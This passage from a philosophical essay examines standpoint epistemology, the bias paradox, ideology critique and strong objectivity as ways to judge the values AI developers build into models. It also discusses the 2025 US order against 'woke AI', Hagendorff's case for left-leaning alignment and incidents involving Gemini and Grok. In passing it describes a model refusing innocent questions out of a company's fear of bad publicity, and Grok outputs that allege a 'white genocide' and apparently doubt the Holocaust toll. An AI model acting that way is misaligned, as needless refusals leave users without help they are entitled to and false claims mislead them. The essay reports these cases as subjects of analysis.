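Cormick's solution is to judge a standpoint the way people judge a clock. A person checks the clock against the time she knows from another source, and if it does well, she trusts it later, when she has nothing else to go by. In the same way, people can use what they already know to find out which groups have noticed important things in the past, and include those groups in future research.

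Cormick's example comes from Medina, who discusses mock-jury experiments by the psychologist Samuel Sommers. Half of the juries were all white and half were racially mixed. The mixed juries raised concerns about racism more often, and their white members did so even more than their black members. Cormick takes this as a reason to make research groups diverse, though he admits that a few artificial experiments cannot support a general claim about diverse groups. A jury can also raise concerns more often without being right more often, since one that saw racism in every case would have scored highest.

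Cormick calls the knowledge in his test neutral, while Ashton would presumably say that it depends on a standpoint too. The difference may matter little in practice. To check a clock, a person only needs some way of telling the time other than that clock. Similarly, a ranking of value targets may depend on a standpoint other than the one it favours. The riders can start from a fact the shareholders also accept, such as the number of riders hurt last year.

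Paul Boghossian thinks that relativism is unstable even if it does not treat all views as equally valid. The relativist in his book *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) holds that no evidence simply justifies a belief, and that people can truly say only that it does so according to some system. A system consists of general rules about which evidence justifies which beliefs. Boghossian argues that if it is never simply true that a particular piece of evidence justifies a particular belief, the general rules are not true either, and it is hard to see why anyone should follow them. He also argues that a claim beginning "according to my system" no longer recommends anything. A shareholder can agree that the riders' target is better according to the riders' values and carry on as before.

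A relativist might answer that the rules are policies she has adopted, so they can't be true or false. That answers the objection that the rules are untrue, but it does nothing to persuade the shareholder, who has adopted other policies.

Critics of AI can avoid these problems by not accepting Dependence. Tobias Engqvist (2020), in *The Bias Paradox*, explains the alternative with a distinction from Ashton and a co-author. Social position may causally influence what people are justified in believing, because it affects what interests them and so what they investigate. Or it may determine what counts as evidence for them at all. The mechanic is an example of causal influence. Claim 2, that every value target reflects the standpoint of those who chose it, requires only causal influence.

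### The bias paradox

Giving up Dependence still leaves a puzzle about criticism. In the 1980s, feminist scholars showed that men's dominance of fields such as history and biology had distorted the work done there. Many of them also rejected impartiality as an ideal, on the grounds that no one can see things from outside their own position. The philosopher Louise Antony noticed that these two criticisms undermine each other, because if impartiality is a bad ideal, it is unclear what is wrong with men's being partial. She named this the bias paradox in 1993. Critics of AI face it when they assert claim 2 and then recommend a target of their own.

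Antony answers that biases are not bad in themselves. In 1993 she proposed judging them by whether they lead people toward the truth or away from it. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, explains that people need biases because any finite body of evidence fits infinitely many theories, so a mind with no leanings could never settle on one. For example, children master a language by about the age of four just from hearing people speak, which the linguist Noam Chomsky explained by supposing that they are born inclined to consider only certain grammars.

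The lecture puts more weight on circumstances, because the same inclination can work well in one place and badly in another. People readily agree that ticks carry Lyme disease, although only a tiny fraction of them do. On a walk in the woods this way of thinking is sensible enough. But it also leads people to blame a whole religion for the violence of a few of its members, especially when the religion is unfamiliar to them. (Selim Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against recognising a non-pejorative sense of the word "bias", but Antony could make her point with another word.)

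Antony's answer works well for factual errors. A critic can say a company chose its raters badly because they miss things, not merely because they have a point of view. She also thinks people who run an inquiry should have no stake in its outcome, so tobacco companies should not pay for research on smoking. Since everybody has interests, she wants inquirers whose interests differ. On that principle, a company that stands to profit from a value target should not be the only judge of it.

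In *The Bias Paradox in Feminist Standpoint Epistemology* (2006), Kristina Rolin answers the paradox with contextualism, the theory that a belief's justification depends on the context in which people are discussing it. As Engqvist describes her model, people may hold a belief by default, but if somebody challenges it they must either defend it or change it. Neither response requires a view from outside all standpoints. Rolin also argues that contextualism turns the epistemic advantage thesis into a hypothesis that researchers can test.

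Engqvist worries that this type of justification may become disconnected from reality, since a group could answer every challenge it hears and still be wrong. This is a practical worry for target A, because if no rater is blind, perhaps nobody will ever challenge the assumption that a good answer includes a chart.

One remedy is to include more people. A later survey by Rolin in *Philosophy of Science* describes four conditions that the philosopher Helen Longino sets for scientific communities. The communities must have public venues for criticism, respond to it, share some standards and give members equal intellectual authority except where their expertise differs. Other feminist philosophers object that racist or sexist scientists could use these conditions to demand a hearing as a neglected minority. Longino's conditions make a community more likely to hear the criticisms it needs, but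 its members still have to decide which criticisms are good.

Engqvist's own solution is to separate two kinds of justification. A belief is subjectively justified if it fits the person's other beliefs. It is objectively justified if her grounds for it also make it likely to be true. He imagines a company that asks its staff whether skin colour affects a person's chance of becoming chief executive. Magnus, a white man from a rich family, answers no because he is sure that his colleagues would treat every candidate fairly. Henry, a cleaner of colour who grew up poor, answers yes because he knows how many people of colour never get the education they would need. Both answers are situated and fit what each man already believes, but Henry's is better because only his grounds lead him to the truth.

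This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't help anyone find out whose position is better, a question Engqvist deliberately leaves open. Engqvist invented the company, so readers know that Henry is right. Staff at a real company would have to investigate, perhaps by comparing the schooling and promotion of different groups. Engqvist also assumes, without argument, that a reality independent of us makes beliefs true or false, which is a modest assumption for a question about promotion.

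In *The bias paradox* (2004), the philosopher Deborah Heikes argues that everyone who rejects absolute objectivity faces this problem, not only feminists. That would include many people on the other side of the argument about AI. Gabriel, for example, accepts that developers cannot avoid moral evaluation, so he too has to explain why some evaluations are better than others. So does any company that admits its principles are not neutral. Heikes's argument is useful against opponents who think only the critics have a problem, but it doesn't solve the problem. Engqvist reports that Heikes sketched a solution, in which rationality has both a subjective and an objective side, but never fully developed it.

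### From facts to values

Antony, Rolin, Engqvist and Cormick developed their replies for beliefs about the world, and all the replies rely at some point on finding out what is true. But a value target is not a belief, and people who disagree about one have no agreed standard to test it against. In *Evidence, Relativism and Progress in Feminist Standpoint Theory*, Ashton counts finding a standard of progress among standpoint theory's difficulties even for science.

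Rolin describes Elizabeth Anderson's argument that facts can support or undermine a value judgment even though they never entail one. Anderson also treats emotional experience as evidence, so a man who admires strict discipline might reasonably reconsider after seeing how frightened his children are. On this view, values can be corrected, and people can hold them without being dogmatic. But Rolin also reports Miriam Solomon's caution that when researchers test values this way, they learn how much the values help research, not whether they are morally correct. Solomon adds that morally bad values sometimes produce good science.

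Facts can settle some disagreements about AI more fully than others. Suppose a mother is afraid that someone is threatening her fifteen-year-old son, and she asks a chatbot whether she should secretly read his messages.

Under target A, the averaged preferences of raters, the chatbot gives the kind of answer raters like. Suppose most of the raters are parents, and they prefer an answer that tells her to go ahead. A critic says their position has misled them, because teenagers know things about monitoring that parents don't, such as how quickly a suspicious boy will switch to another app. This is a factual claim, well suited to Cormick's test. Researchers could ask parents and teenagers to predict what happens when parents monitor their children, and see who was right. If the teenagers did better, parents too would have a reason to want their advice, since it would help them protect their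 children.

But suppose the research finds that monitoring makes boys slightly safer and much more resentful. Some raters will care more about the boy's safety, and others about his privacy. Averaging their scores produces an answer, but no experiment can show that the average gives safety and privacy the right weight, or whether a teenager's preference should count for as much as a parent's. The boy's account of how humiliating it is to be watched, which the raters may have underestimated, is good evidence in Anderson's sense, but the mother's fear is evidence too.

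Under target B, the developer's written principles, the answer must be harmless. Whether reading the messages would damage the boy's trust in his mother is a question of fact. But suppose she reads them and he never finds out. One person says he came to no harm, because his life went on as it would have otherwise. Another says she harmed him by invading his privacy. They agree about what happened to him but disagree about what "harmless" should cover. Antony's 1993 test, which sorts biases by whether they lead to the truth, can't settle this unless there is a truth about harm that one of them has missed.

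Yudkowsky's procedure for target C, coherent extrapolated volition, corrects people's factual mistakes before it consults their wishes, which is a reason to expect this target to do best. The imagined parents and teenagers already know what monitoring does. Whether they would then agree with one another is in a way a question of fact, but it concerns people who don't exist, and nobody knows how to answer it. If they would disagree, target C gives no guidance on the mother's question. Even if they would agree, a critic can still ask why we should follow these people, since people idealised differently might know the same facts and give a different answer.

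Many disputes about value targets are about consequences, so the replies to the bias paradox can settle a good deal, though not how much each consequence matters.

Antony extends her account to values and meets the same difficulty. She thinks that parents should favour their own children, because children need love, and duty alone would not move most people to do everything a child needs. This partiality becomes wrong when a few families already hold an unjust share of the wealth, since other parents then cannot do as much for their children. Her solution is to make society fairer rather than to make parents less loving. Justice has the role here that truth had in the argument about ticks. But people disagree about what justice requires, whereas they largely agree about how to find out whether a tick carries a disease. Antony draws on Kant and John Rawls, and a libertarian who thinks that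 the rich families are entitled to everything they have would deny that her example contains any injustice.

### What could take the place of truth?

Moral realists and constructivists give different answers. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks or feels. If they are right, the replies apply here with little change. Either it is wrong for the mother to read the messages or it isn't, and some people may be better placed to tell, as Henry was about promotion. One value target is better than another, on this view, if it fits the moral facts more closely.

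Cormick's test is hard for a realist to apply because she needs some moral judgments she can trust before she knows whose standpoint is reliable. She has a few, such as the judgment that slavery was wrong, which almost everyone now accepts. Many enslaved people saw this while educated slaveholders were writing books defending slavery. That record counts in favour of the enslaved people's standpoint, though a relativist will reply that it does so only by the values people happen to hold today. The record is also a weak guide to new questions, because someone can be right about slavery and have no particular insight into teenagers' messages. A company can also be realist and believe that its own principles describe the moral facts.

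Constructivists think a moral claim is correct if it would result from a suitable way of choosing or reasoning, rather than if it matches a moral truth that exists independently of us. In Rawls's version, people choose principles of justice without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, gifted or not. A similar approach might work for the mother's question, if people had to choose a rule about monitoring without knowing whether they would be the parent or the child. A critic could then object that the parents on target A's panel knew which they would be. Target C also resembles constructivism, since it is based on what people would want under better conditions.

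But a constructivist has to defend the procedure. Rawls gives everyone equal standing, and a father who thinks God has put him in charge of his household may not accept that. Constructivists disagree about how to answer him. Those who follow Kant argue that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to respecting others who do. If they are right, the critic has a reason that applies to people in every social position, but many philosophers doubt the argument works. Those who follow Hume think that what a person has reason to do depends on what he already values. Two people could then disagree even if both reason perfectly, and nobody could show by neutral argument which of them is right.

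Even on Hume's view, a critic can argue with the father from what he already values, as she did with the police chief. He probably also wants his son to trust him and to grow up able to look after himself, and secret monitoring may make both less likely. She runs out of arguments only if his values would still favour monitoring after he had learned all the facts and removed every inconsistency. A constructivist who follows Hume could not then say, as a realist could, that he was mistaken, but she might have good reasons of her own for trying to stop him.

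## Does ideology critique discredit the critics along with their targets?

Someone who cannot persuade an opponent can still try to explain why the opponent holds his beliefs. He might say that a father thinks God put him in charge of his household because his own father taught him so, or that executives like their company's principles because the principles sell. Ideology critique relies on explanations like these, and both sides of an argument can use them. If a developer's place in society discredits the values she wants an AI to have, the critic's place in society seems to discredit the critique too.

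### Mannheim's paradox

The sociologist Karl Mannheim described how people get into this difficulty in *Ideology and Utopia* (1929). They begin by distrusting particular statements. For example, a factory owner says higher wages would ruin the town, and his workers suspect he is thinking of his profits. Both sides still agree on what would settle the matter, such as the firm's accounts. Later the distrust spreads to the opponent's whole way of thinking, including his concepts and his idea of proof. A Marxist may argue that an economist who treats labour as one more commodity cannot even state the workers' complaint.

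Mannheim thought Marxists had gone this far but had examined only their opponents in this way. Their opponents could do the same to Marxism. He concluded that a consistent investigator has to treat her own views as she treats everyone else's. He held that social position shapes all thought about society and politics, though he largely exempted mathematics and the natural sciences. Ideology critique would then change from a weapon into a field of research, the sociology of knowledge.

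The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz called this problem "Mannheim's paradox" in *Ideology as a Cultural System* (1964). If all social thought is ideological, so is the theory of ideology, and it is hard to tell where ideology stops and social science begins. Geertz noticed that social scientists mostly used the word for other people's opinions, so their supposedly scientific term was itself partisan. He wanted them to study how ideologies work before judging them. For example, when American unions called a 1947 law restricting them a "slave labor law", a scholar who merely marked the phrase as false would miss what the metaphor did for the unions. This is good advice for describing ideologies, but a person choosing between value targets also needs to know which claims are true.

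Mannheim denied that he was a relativist. Relativists, he thought, still expected all truth to resemble 2 × 2 = 4, which looks the same from every position, and they despaired when political thought did not. He called his own view "relationism". It holds that people can state some knowledge only from a particular position, but that this knowledge can still be right or wrong. He compared this to seeing a house. Everyone sees it from some direction, but a man at the front door can still describe it wrongly, and someone who knows where each observer stands can work out how their views fit together. When social perspectives conflict, Mannheim preferred the one that is most comprehensive and most fruitful in dealing with evidence.

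The comparison is of limited help because views of a house can be combined using geometry that everyone accepts, while delivery riders and shareholders have no such shared method for combining their views of fair pay. Mannheim also needs to defend his preference for comprehensive and fruitful perspectives. If it is only a product of his own social position, his opponents can ignore it. If it holds for everyone, then some judgments about social thought are valid whatever the social position of the person making them, and he has to explain which ones.

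Mannheim also hoped that intellectuals could combine conflicting outlooks. They come from many classes and their education exposes them to these outlooks, so he thought them "relatively unattached" to any one class. The sociologist Robert Merton (1941), in *Karl Mannheim and the Sociology of Knowledge*, compared such efforts to Baron Münchhausen's boast that he had pulled himself out of a swamp. Intellectuals have salaries and reputations to protect, and nothing in Mannheim's theory exempts their thinking from the influence of those interests. The philosopher Karl Popper objected in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that Mannheim looked for objectivity in individual thinkers. In science, Popper argued, objectivity comes from people criticising one another in public, which does not require any of them to be free of bias.

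A modest version of Mannheim's idea is still defensible, since people with varied backgrounds may notice more. But AI laboratories also recruit educated people from many countries, and few critics think this makes the laboratories' intended values for their models trustworthy.

### When an origin counts against a belief

Mannheim himself saw that explaining where an idea came from does not refute it. Philosophers call the opposite assumption the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemistry, but benzene does have a ring structure, and chemists believe this because of later tests.

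Sometimes, though, the origin of a belief matters. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. If a woman learns that her belief comes entirely from the pill, she should stop relying on that belief until she has checked a history book. The belief is true, but the pill would have given it to her even if Napoleon had won.

In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), the philosopher Guy Kahane sets out the general form of such reasoning, which relies on showing that a belief came from a process that does not track the truth. With the history book added, it runs:

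1. A person holds a belief because of some process.
2. That process would have produced the belief whether or not it was correct.
3. She has no other good reason for the belief.
4. So she is not justified in holding it.

A critic who shows only that a belief comes from a social position has not shown that it is insensitive to the truth. Green's desert scientists would not have reported evaporation if there had been none, so their reports were sensitive to the truth. Mannheim's paradox arises only for someone who equates being shaped by a position with being insensitive to the truth.

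The test needs a small adjustment for value targets, because they are good or bad rather than true or false, and because it is hard to imagine what would have happened if, say, cruelty had been right. The practical test is whether the people who chose a target would have chosen differently if the evidence and arguments had supported a different one.

Target B, the principles that a developer writes for its own model, is an obvious candidate for debunking because the developer earns money from the model. But the test gives different results for different principles. Because helpfulness sells, a company would probably have chosen it whether or not helpful chatbots are good for people, so its choice is almost no evidence that they are. Harmlessness is a mixed case. A rule against explaining how to make nerve gas protects the public, but fear of bad publicity could also lead a company to make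 its model refuse innocent questions. Honesty can cost money, since some customers prefer flattery. If a company keeps its model honest where flattery would sell better, something besides revenue explains the principle.

A critic can investigate this by looking at what the company did when a principle began to lose it customers, or by comparing its principles with those of a developer that sells nothing. She also has to deal with line 3. The case against giving out nerve gas recipes is good no matter who makes it or how they earn their money. For most of target B, then, the argument from revenue removes a reason to defer to the company, and outsiders have to judge the principles on their merits. The argument does more damage to claims that outsiders can't check, such as a company's assurance that its model follows the principles.

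The critic has to pass the same test. A professor who studies power gets little credit for reporting that she found none, and an activist group needs something to campaign against. If a critic would have called any value target an instrument of domination, her saying so about this one is no evidence that it is. It is a bad sign if she treats every possible fact as confirmation, for example by saying that a chatbot is protecting employers when it declines to discuss a strike and turning dissent into a product when it discusses one. It is a better sign if she has ever examined a target and cleared it of a charge. Green does fairly well on this test, because his argument about wage theft depends on figures that could have come out the other way.

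Critics may answer that a company, unlike a professor, can impose its values on millions of people. That is a good reason to investigate companies first, but it doesn't affect whether the professor is right.

### Borrowing the standard from the developer

A critic can avoid much of this argument by holding people to ideals they already profess. This method is called immanent critique, and Marxists used it when they compared employers' praise of freedom and equality with the lives of their workers. Because the standard belongs to the people she criticises, they cannot dismiss it as a product of her position.

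The *OpenAI Charter* (2018), for example, says the company's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and it promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". A critic can point out that the OpenAI team admitted aligning an early model mostly to its own raters and researchers. She can then argue that people who weren't consulted are less likely to benefit, so OpenAI has reason, by its own standard, to consult more of them.

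OpenAI can fairly reply that the early model was not artificial general intelligence, and that people can benefit from things they had no part in designing, such as vaccines. To answer, the critic needs evidence, perhaps that the model gives worse medical advice to people unlike the raters. This is progress, because the dispute is now about facts that both sides consider relevant.

The method has limits, because a vague ideal is easy to reinterpret and a company can end its hypocrisy by lowering the ideal as well as by improving its conduct. The critic would have nothing to use against a developer that promised only to maximise profit. In *Critique of Forms of Life*, the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi therefore distinguishes immanent critique from a demand only for consistency, which she calls internal criticism. In immanent critique as she understands it, the ideal changes along with the practice.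 For example, workers who noticed that equal contracts left them poor came to want a fuller equality. Jaeggi counts such a change as an improvement if it solves a problem that the old arrangement created and could not solve. But people may also disagree about what counts as a problem, since the workers' employers may have thought the system was working well.

### Haslanger's case against neutral ground

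The philosopher Sally Haslanger rejects the assumption behind the demand for a better foundation. In an essay for the journal Glass Bead, she argues that critique "cannot and should not seek a neutral 'ground.'"

Haslanger begins by making the problem harder. Following the French Marxist Louis Althusser, she thinks of ideology less as a set of beliefs than as practices that train people's perceptions, desires and bodies. A woman who has mastered the rules of feminine appearance may be proud of her skill and stand to lose by giving it up, so her own experience is an uncertain guide to whether the rules are just. Some early feminists looked for a more reliable basis for criticism in the female body, including experiences such as pregnancy and childbirth. Haslanger replies that not all women have these experiences and that people have to interpret even bodily feelings. A correct description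 of a body also doesn't establish that anything is unjust.

Haslanger's solution is holism, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's view that experience tests beliefs together rather than one at a time. She adds emotions and values to what people test. People can do this from within society because its practices conflict with one another and leave some people discontented. Their suffering is a sign that something is wrong, though it can mislead. She also thinks that a rule of value-neutrality can protect injustice, since inquirers who are only allowed to describe an unjust arrangement cannot criticize it. She points out that medicine would fail completely if the value of health did not guide it.

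Haslanger recognizes that critics of the present order want different things. She says traditionalist and nationalist movements may be right that people have lost something valuable and still be wrong to want to restore older injustices. She offers four tests for a movement's standpoint: whether it is adequate to the evidence, whether it is open to criticism, whether it silences the people affected or undermines their credibility, and whether its ideas give people a workable basis for living together.

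These tests are useful because nobody has to be on the left to accept them, but they are weaker at the end of an argument than at the start. Haslanger's own account of ideology leads one to expect that a well-informed and orderly society could treat some members badly with their agreement. At that point she relies on a commitment to justice, which her opponents understand differently. She accepts that people can always contest whether a standpoint is adequate. Her argument defeats the demand that critics find neutral ground before they begin, but if two outlooks both pass her tests, she gives no rule for choosing between them.

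### The order against "woke AI"

Critics on the left developed most of these arguments, but the United States government now also accuses AI systems of ideology. On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order about the language models that federal agencies buy. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), he said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models".

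Trump's main target in the order is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which he describes as replacing truth with preferred outcomes. He gives three examples without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" anyone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. This is recognisably an ideology critique, because Trump claims that the outputs are distorted, attributes the distortion to the developers' commitments, and complains that it leads to discrimination.

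Vice President JD Vance has since put more weight on who the developers are. *Vance warns of political bias in AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports on a speech he gave in Alabama on December 1, 2026. In a passage quoted in The New Republic's *The Right's “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, Vance described the makers of nearly every powerful model, with the possible exception of Elon Musk, as extremely secular and extremely progressive. He warned that without accountability, "they will embed their worldview into every search, every chat". His argument is close to claim 2, but he also infers that a target is untrustworthy if it reflects its makers' standpoint.

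Under the order, agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet the requirement to disclose such judgments by sharing documents such as its system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time, it can charge the vendor for removing the model.

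The word "intentionally" means that the rule mostly requires impartial aims, not equal effects. Its disclosure provision resembles Green's request that data scientists state their principles openly. But DEI is the only dogma Trump names, which is an odd way to begin a rule about impartiality.

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on December 11, 2025. It restates the neutrality principle without mentioning DEI or defining "ideological", and it gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their procurement policies. Agencies must ask vendors for a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data, help for users and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for more, including content filters and the results of political bias tests, such as one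 that compares a model's answers to paired prompts on political topics. The guidance exempts national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply it there too, and it lapses after two years unless his office extends it.

Two large buyers have since applied the principles differently. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, took two rounds of public comments on its draft contract terms. Lawyers at Baker Botts objected that a draft gave no standard for distinguishing ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. As Will reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), the version effective October 19 drops the ban on ideological judgments and asks vendors for "reasonable efforts" at factual accuracy. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at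 any time. These terms are agency policy until the GSA withdraws them or makes a formal rule.

The Pentagon kept the original language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 20 memo that calls compliance mandatory and includes model contract terms, which officials may adapt. Under those terms, contractors have 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

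The policy may also spread beyond government purchasing. The New Republic reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed treating "undisclosed ideological objectives" in AI outputs as possible consumer deception. Vance wants Congress to pass protections for free speech.

### Does alignment have to lean left?

The ethicist Thilo Hagendorff agrees with Trump that AI models lean left, and thinks they should. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025), he argues that any model trained to be harmless and honest "must necessarily exhibit left-wing political bias". He says that avoiding harm, treating groups fairly and respecting scientific evidence are closely associated with the left. Developers' guidelines leave out values that conservatives stress more, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. He concludes that researchers who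 treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment.

Much of Hagendorff's evidence that models lean left comes from political questionnaires. In one study, GPT-4's ordinary answers resembled those it gave when impersonating supporters of the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and Labour in Britain. He admits that many such studies use poor methods and that results vary with the topic and the wording. He accepts the overall finding because so many studies agree, but they could agree because they share a flaw.

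His argument from honesty is the better one. If a false belief about vaccines is more common on the right, an honest model will contradict the right more often on that subject. A model that took a middle position would look more balanced but be less truthful. He cites research in which pushing models towards truthfulness also moved them to the left. Trump's own truth-seeking principle would require the honest answer. But this argument covers only questions of fact, and an honest model would also have to contradict any false beliefs more common on the left.

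The argument from harmlessness does not show that the lean is inevitable. Many conservatives oppose abortion because they think it gravely harms someone, and a developer who agreed with them could train a model to be harmless by that standard. Hagendorff mentions a possible "right-wing alignment" built around community, authority and sacredness, and says current discussions of alignment don't consider it. If so, the lean results from developers' choices.

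He also cites research finding that liberals score higher on openness and reflective thinking, and that conservatives show more cognitive rigidity. Even if these averages are right, they describe the people who hold a view and don't show whether the view is correct. Using them to judge the view is the same mistake as dismissing a value target because its authors are rich.

Hagendorff thinks neutrality is undesirable because it would mean relativism or indifference to harm. That is a fair objection to a model with no values at all, but not to a developer who tries to be impartial between contested views of harm. Hagendorff also allows that developers might approximate neutrality.

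### The same argument from opposite sides

So Hagendorff and Trump agree that developers build progressive values into their models, but draw opposite conclusions. Trump and his predecessor, Joe Biden, have disagreed in much the same way, because Trump sees what Biden regarded as correcting a bias as a bias itself. A commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, contrasts Biden's warning that AI had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities" with Trump's description of Biden's concern for equity as a "toxic" ideology.

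Opponents' use of the same form of argument doesn't refute ideology critique, just as questioning witnesses isn't discredited because prosecutors and defence lawyers both do it. An argument of this form can be sound in one case and unsound in another, depending on whether its premises are true. The two sides' charges can even both be true, since a company could build progressive opinions into a chatbot and also use it to protect its own power. But opponents' use of the form does undermine any critic who thought that naming someone's social position was enough, because Vance can do that just as easily.

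The historical pictures are Trump's best example. Google paused its Gemini model's generation of pictures of people in February 2024 after users obtained images of this type. Google said it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. This example meets the condition for debunking very well, because the model would have varied the race of the figures whether or not the historical people varied in race.

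Trump's case is much weaker where his order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the things that DEI brings into AI, because he doesn't argue that claims using these concepts are false. Researchers have tested whether employers discriminate by race by sending them matched applications under different names and counting the replies. If a user asks about such discrimination, a truthful answer has to include the results, even if an official regards the topic as ideological. If agencies applied the order's neutrality principle broadly enough to exclude those results, it would conflict with the truth-seeking principle.

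Vance's inference from developers' religion and politics has the same weakness as line 1 of the debunking argument, because he needs evidence that their opinions reach the models. Hagendorff provides some, reporting that the lean seems to enter in the later stages of training, when developers shape a model's behaviour. Meta, however, has attributed the lean to the text on the internet. If Meta is right, nobody introduced it intentionally, and the order's ban on intentional bias would not apply.

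The evidence about Musk, the one developer Vance was inclined to exempt, is more direct. In July 2025, The New Republic recounts, Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok's answer was falling birth rates. Nothing relevant about Western civilisation had changed overnight, so the new answer could be right, but the fact that Grok gave it is no evidence that it is. A New York Times analysis put 41 political questions to several versions of Grok and found that by July 11 its answers had moved right on more than half of them and left on about a third.

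Haslanger's tests also apply to both sides. The GSA welcomed criticism when it took comments and dropped language that people objected to, but it was less open when it reserved the right to test models for any "other factors" it chooses. Hagendorff fails a different test when he calls the views that a more balanced model would accommodate "morally regressive", which undermines the credibility of people who hold those views before they have made their case.

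The most effective challenge to the government so far has been immanent, meaning that it applies the government's own standard. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, reports that a coalition including her own organisation told the budget office that buying Grok breaks Trump's order. The coalition cited Grok outputs alleging a "white genocide" in South Africa and apparently casting doubt on the Holocaust death toll. When she wrote in March 2026, the Pentagon was still offering Grok on a platform used by more than three million people. Hickok also complains that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves. Her group has campaigned for years for stricter rules on AI purchasing, so an official might suspect her motives, but he can check Grok's outputs against Trump's order without sharing her view of DEI.

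## What is strong objectivity, and can it rank value targets?

Hickok's coalition could use Trump's order against the purchase of Grok because Trump had already written a standard into it. Critics who want to recommend their own value target have to supply their own standard. Standpoint theorists most often offer strong objectivity, which Sandra Harding developed in the early 1990s.

### How shared values escape notice

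Feminist researchers in biology and the social sciences had found a great deal of sexist bias in work that passed for value-neutral. Their own research had an open political purpose, yet it was often less distorted. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, asks how that could happen.

Some feminists answered that the earlier scientists had been careless and should have followed their own methods more strictly. Harding thinks this is only part of the explanation, because the methods don't expose values that all the scientists share. When different people repeat an experiment, the values on which they differ tend to show, since their reports vary while the thing they are studying stays the same. But if a profession excludes women and African Americans, its members can repeat one another's work for decades without noticing a prejudice they have in common.

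Harding doesn't use mathematics, but a simple model shows how the problem would affect target A, the averaged preferences of raters. Suppose that rater *i* gives an answer the score

*r*ᵢ = *q* + *s* + *d*ᵢ

where *q* is the score the answer deserves, *s* is a bias that all the raters share, and *d*ᵢ is the rater's personal bias. Subtracting one rater's score from another's leaves *d*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ. The shared bias has cancelled out, so no comparison among these raters can reveal it. Averaging doesn't remove it either. If the personal biases are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², their average over *n* raters has variance σ²/*n*. As the developer hires more raters, the average score therefore settles on *q* + *s*. If she judges the quality of her data by how closely the raters agree, she will be most satisfied when they differ little, however large the bias they share.

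The second gap is in the choice of questions. Scientific methods mostly govern how people test a hypothesis, and give little guidance on which problems deserve study or which concepts to use. Harding takes an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Men in managerial jobs could spend their days on abstract work because women fed them, cleaned for them and looked after their children. The better the women did this, the less it looked like work, and sociobiologists could attribute it to the natural altruism of females. Someone who starts from these women's daily lives will ask why the tasks fall to them, and what follows for the economy and the state.

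Harding therefore argues that inquiry should start from marginalised lives. These lives supply the problems, not the solutions, which may lie with other people, such as the officials whose policies shape those lives. Anyone can start from them. Hegel, who wasn't a slave, argued that the relation of master and slave is easier to understand from the slave's activities. Harding calls this starting point necessary for maximising objectivity, but not sufficient.

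She also asks inquirers to explain their own beliefs by the same kinds of social causes they use to explain other people's, which she calls strong reflexivity. In her view, a laboratory cannot do this alone, because the most critical study of a scientific community has to be done from the perspective of people that community has marginalised.

### Objectivity without neutrality

Harding argues that neutrality is too weak because in practice it removes only the values on which recognised experts disagree. She also objects that it is too strict, since it requires experts to remove all values, including those that improve research. She claims that values which advance democracy have regularly led to less distorted beliefs. She uses "democracy" to mean real dialogue within a community, not just elections.

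Harding (1995), in *Strong objectivity*, goes further and calls neutrality an obstacle to objectivity when distorting interests have shaped a research project from the start. In predictive policing, for example, an analyst might scrupulously check the software's forecasts against police records while taking no view on what the police should record. She would confirm that the software works well, but she would also have accepted the decision to ignore wage theft.

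Harding keeps the word "objectivity" for two of the ideas behind it, that power should not decide what counts as knowledge and that there should be a gap between how a group wants the world to be and how it is. Both ideas apply to feminists too. She says some feminists have given distorted accounts of race and class, and their critics appeal to objectivity.

Harding denies that any of this is relativism. She accepts that people believe different things, but not that their beliefs are equally good. In her view, the claim that battered women are responsible for what happens to them is not as true as its denial, just as the claim that the earth is flat is not as true as the claim that it is round. She also thinks that relativism mainly attracts dominant groups, who turn to it when they can no longer ignore their critics. She applies her view of history to standpoint theory too, and expects more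 useful theories to replace it one day.

This is a good answer to the charge that Harding treats all standpoints as equal. Ashton would reply that it doesn't rule out a milder relativism, in which people can rank standpoints but not neutrally. Harding's examples are also mostly claims that evidence can refute, so her case, like the replies to the bias paradox, is limited when people disagree about values.

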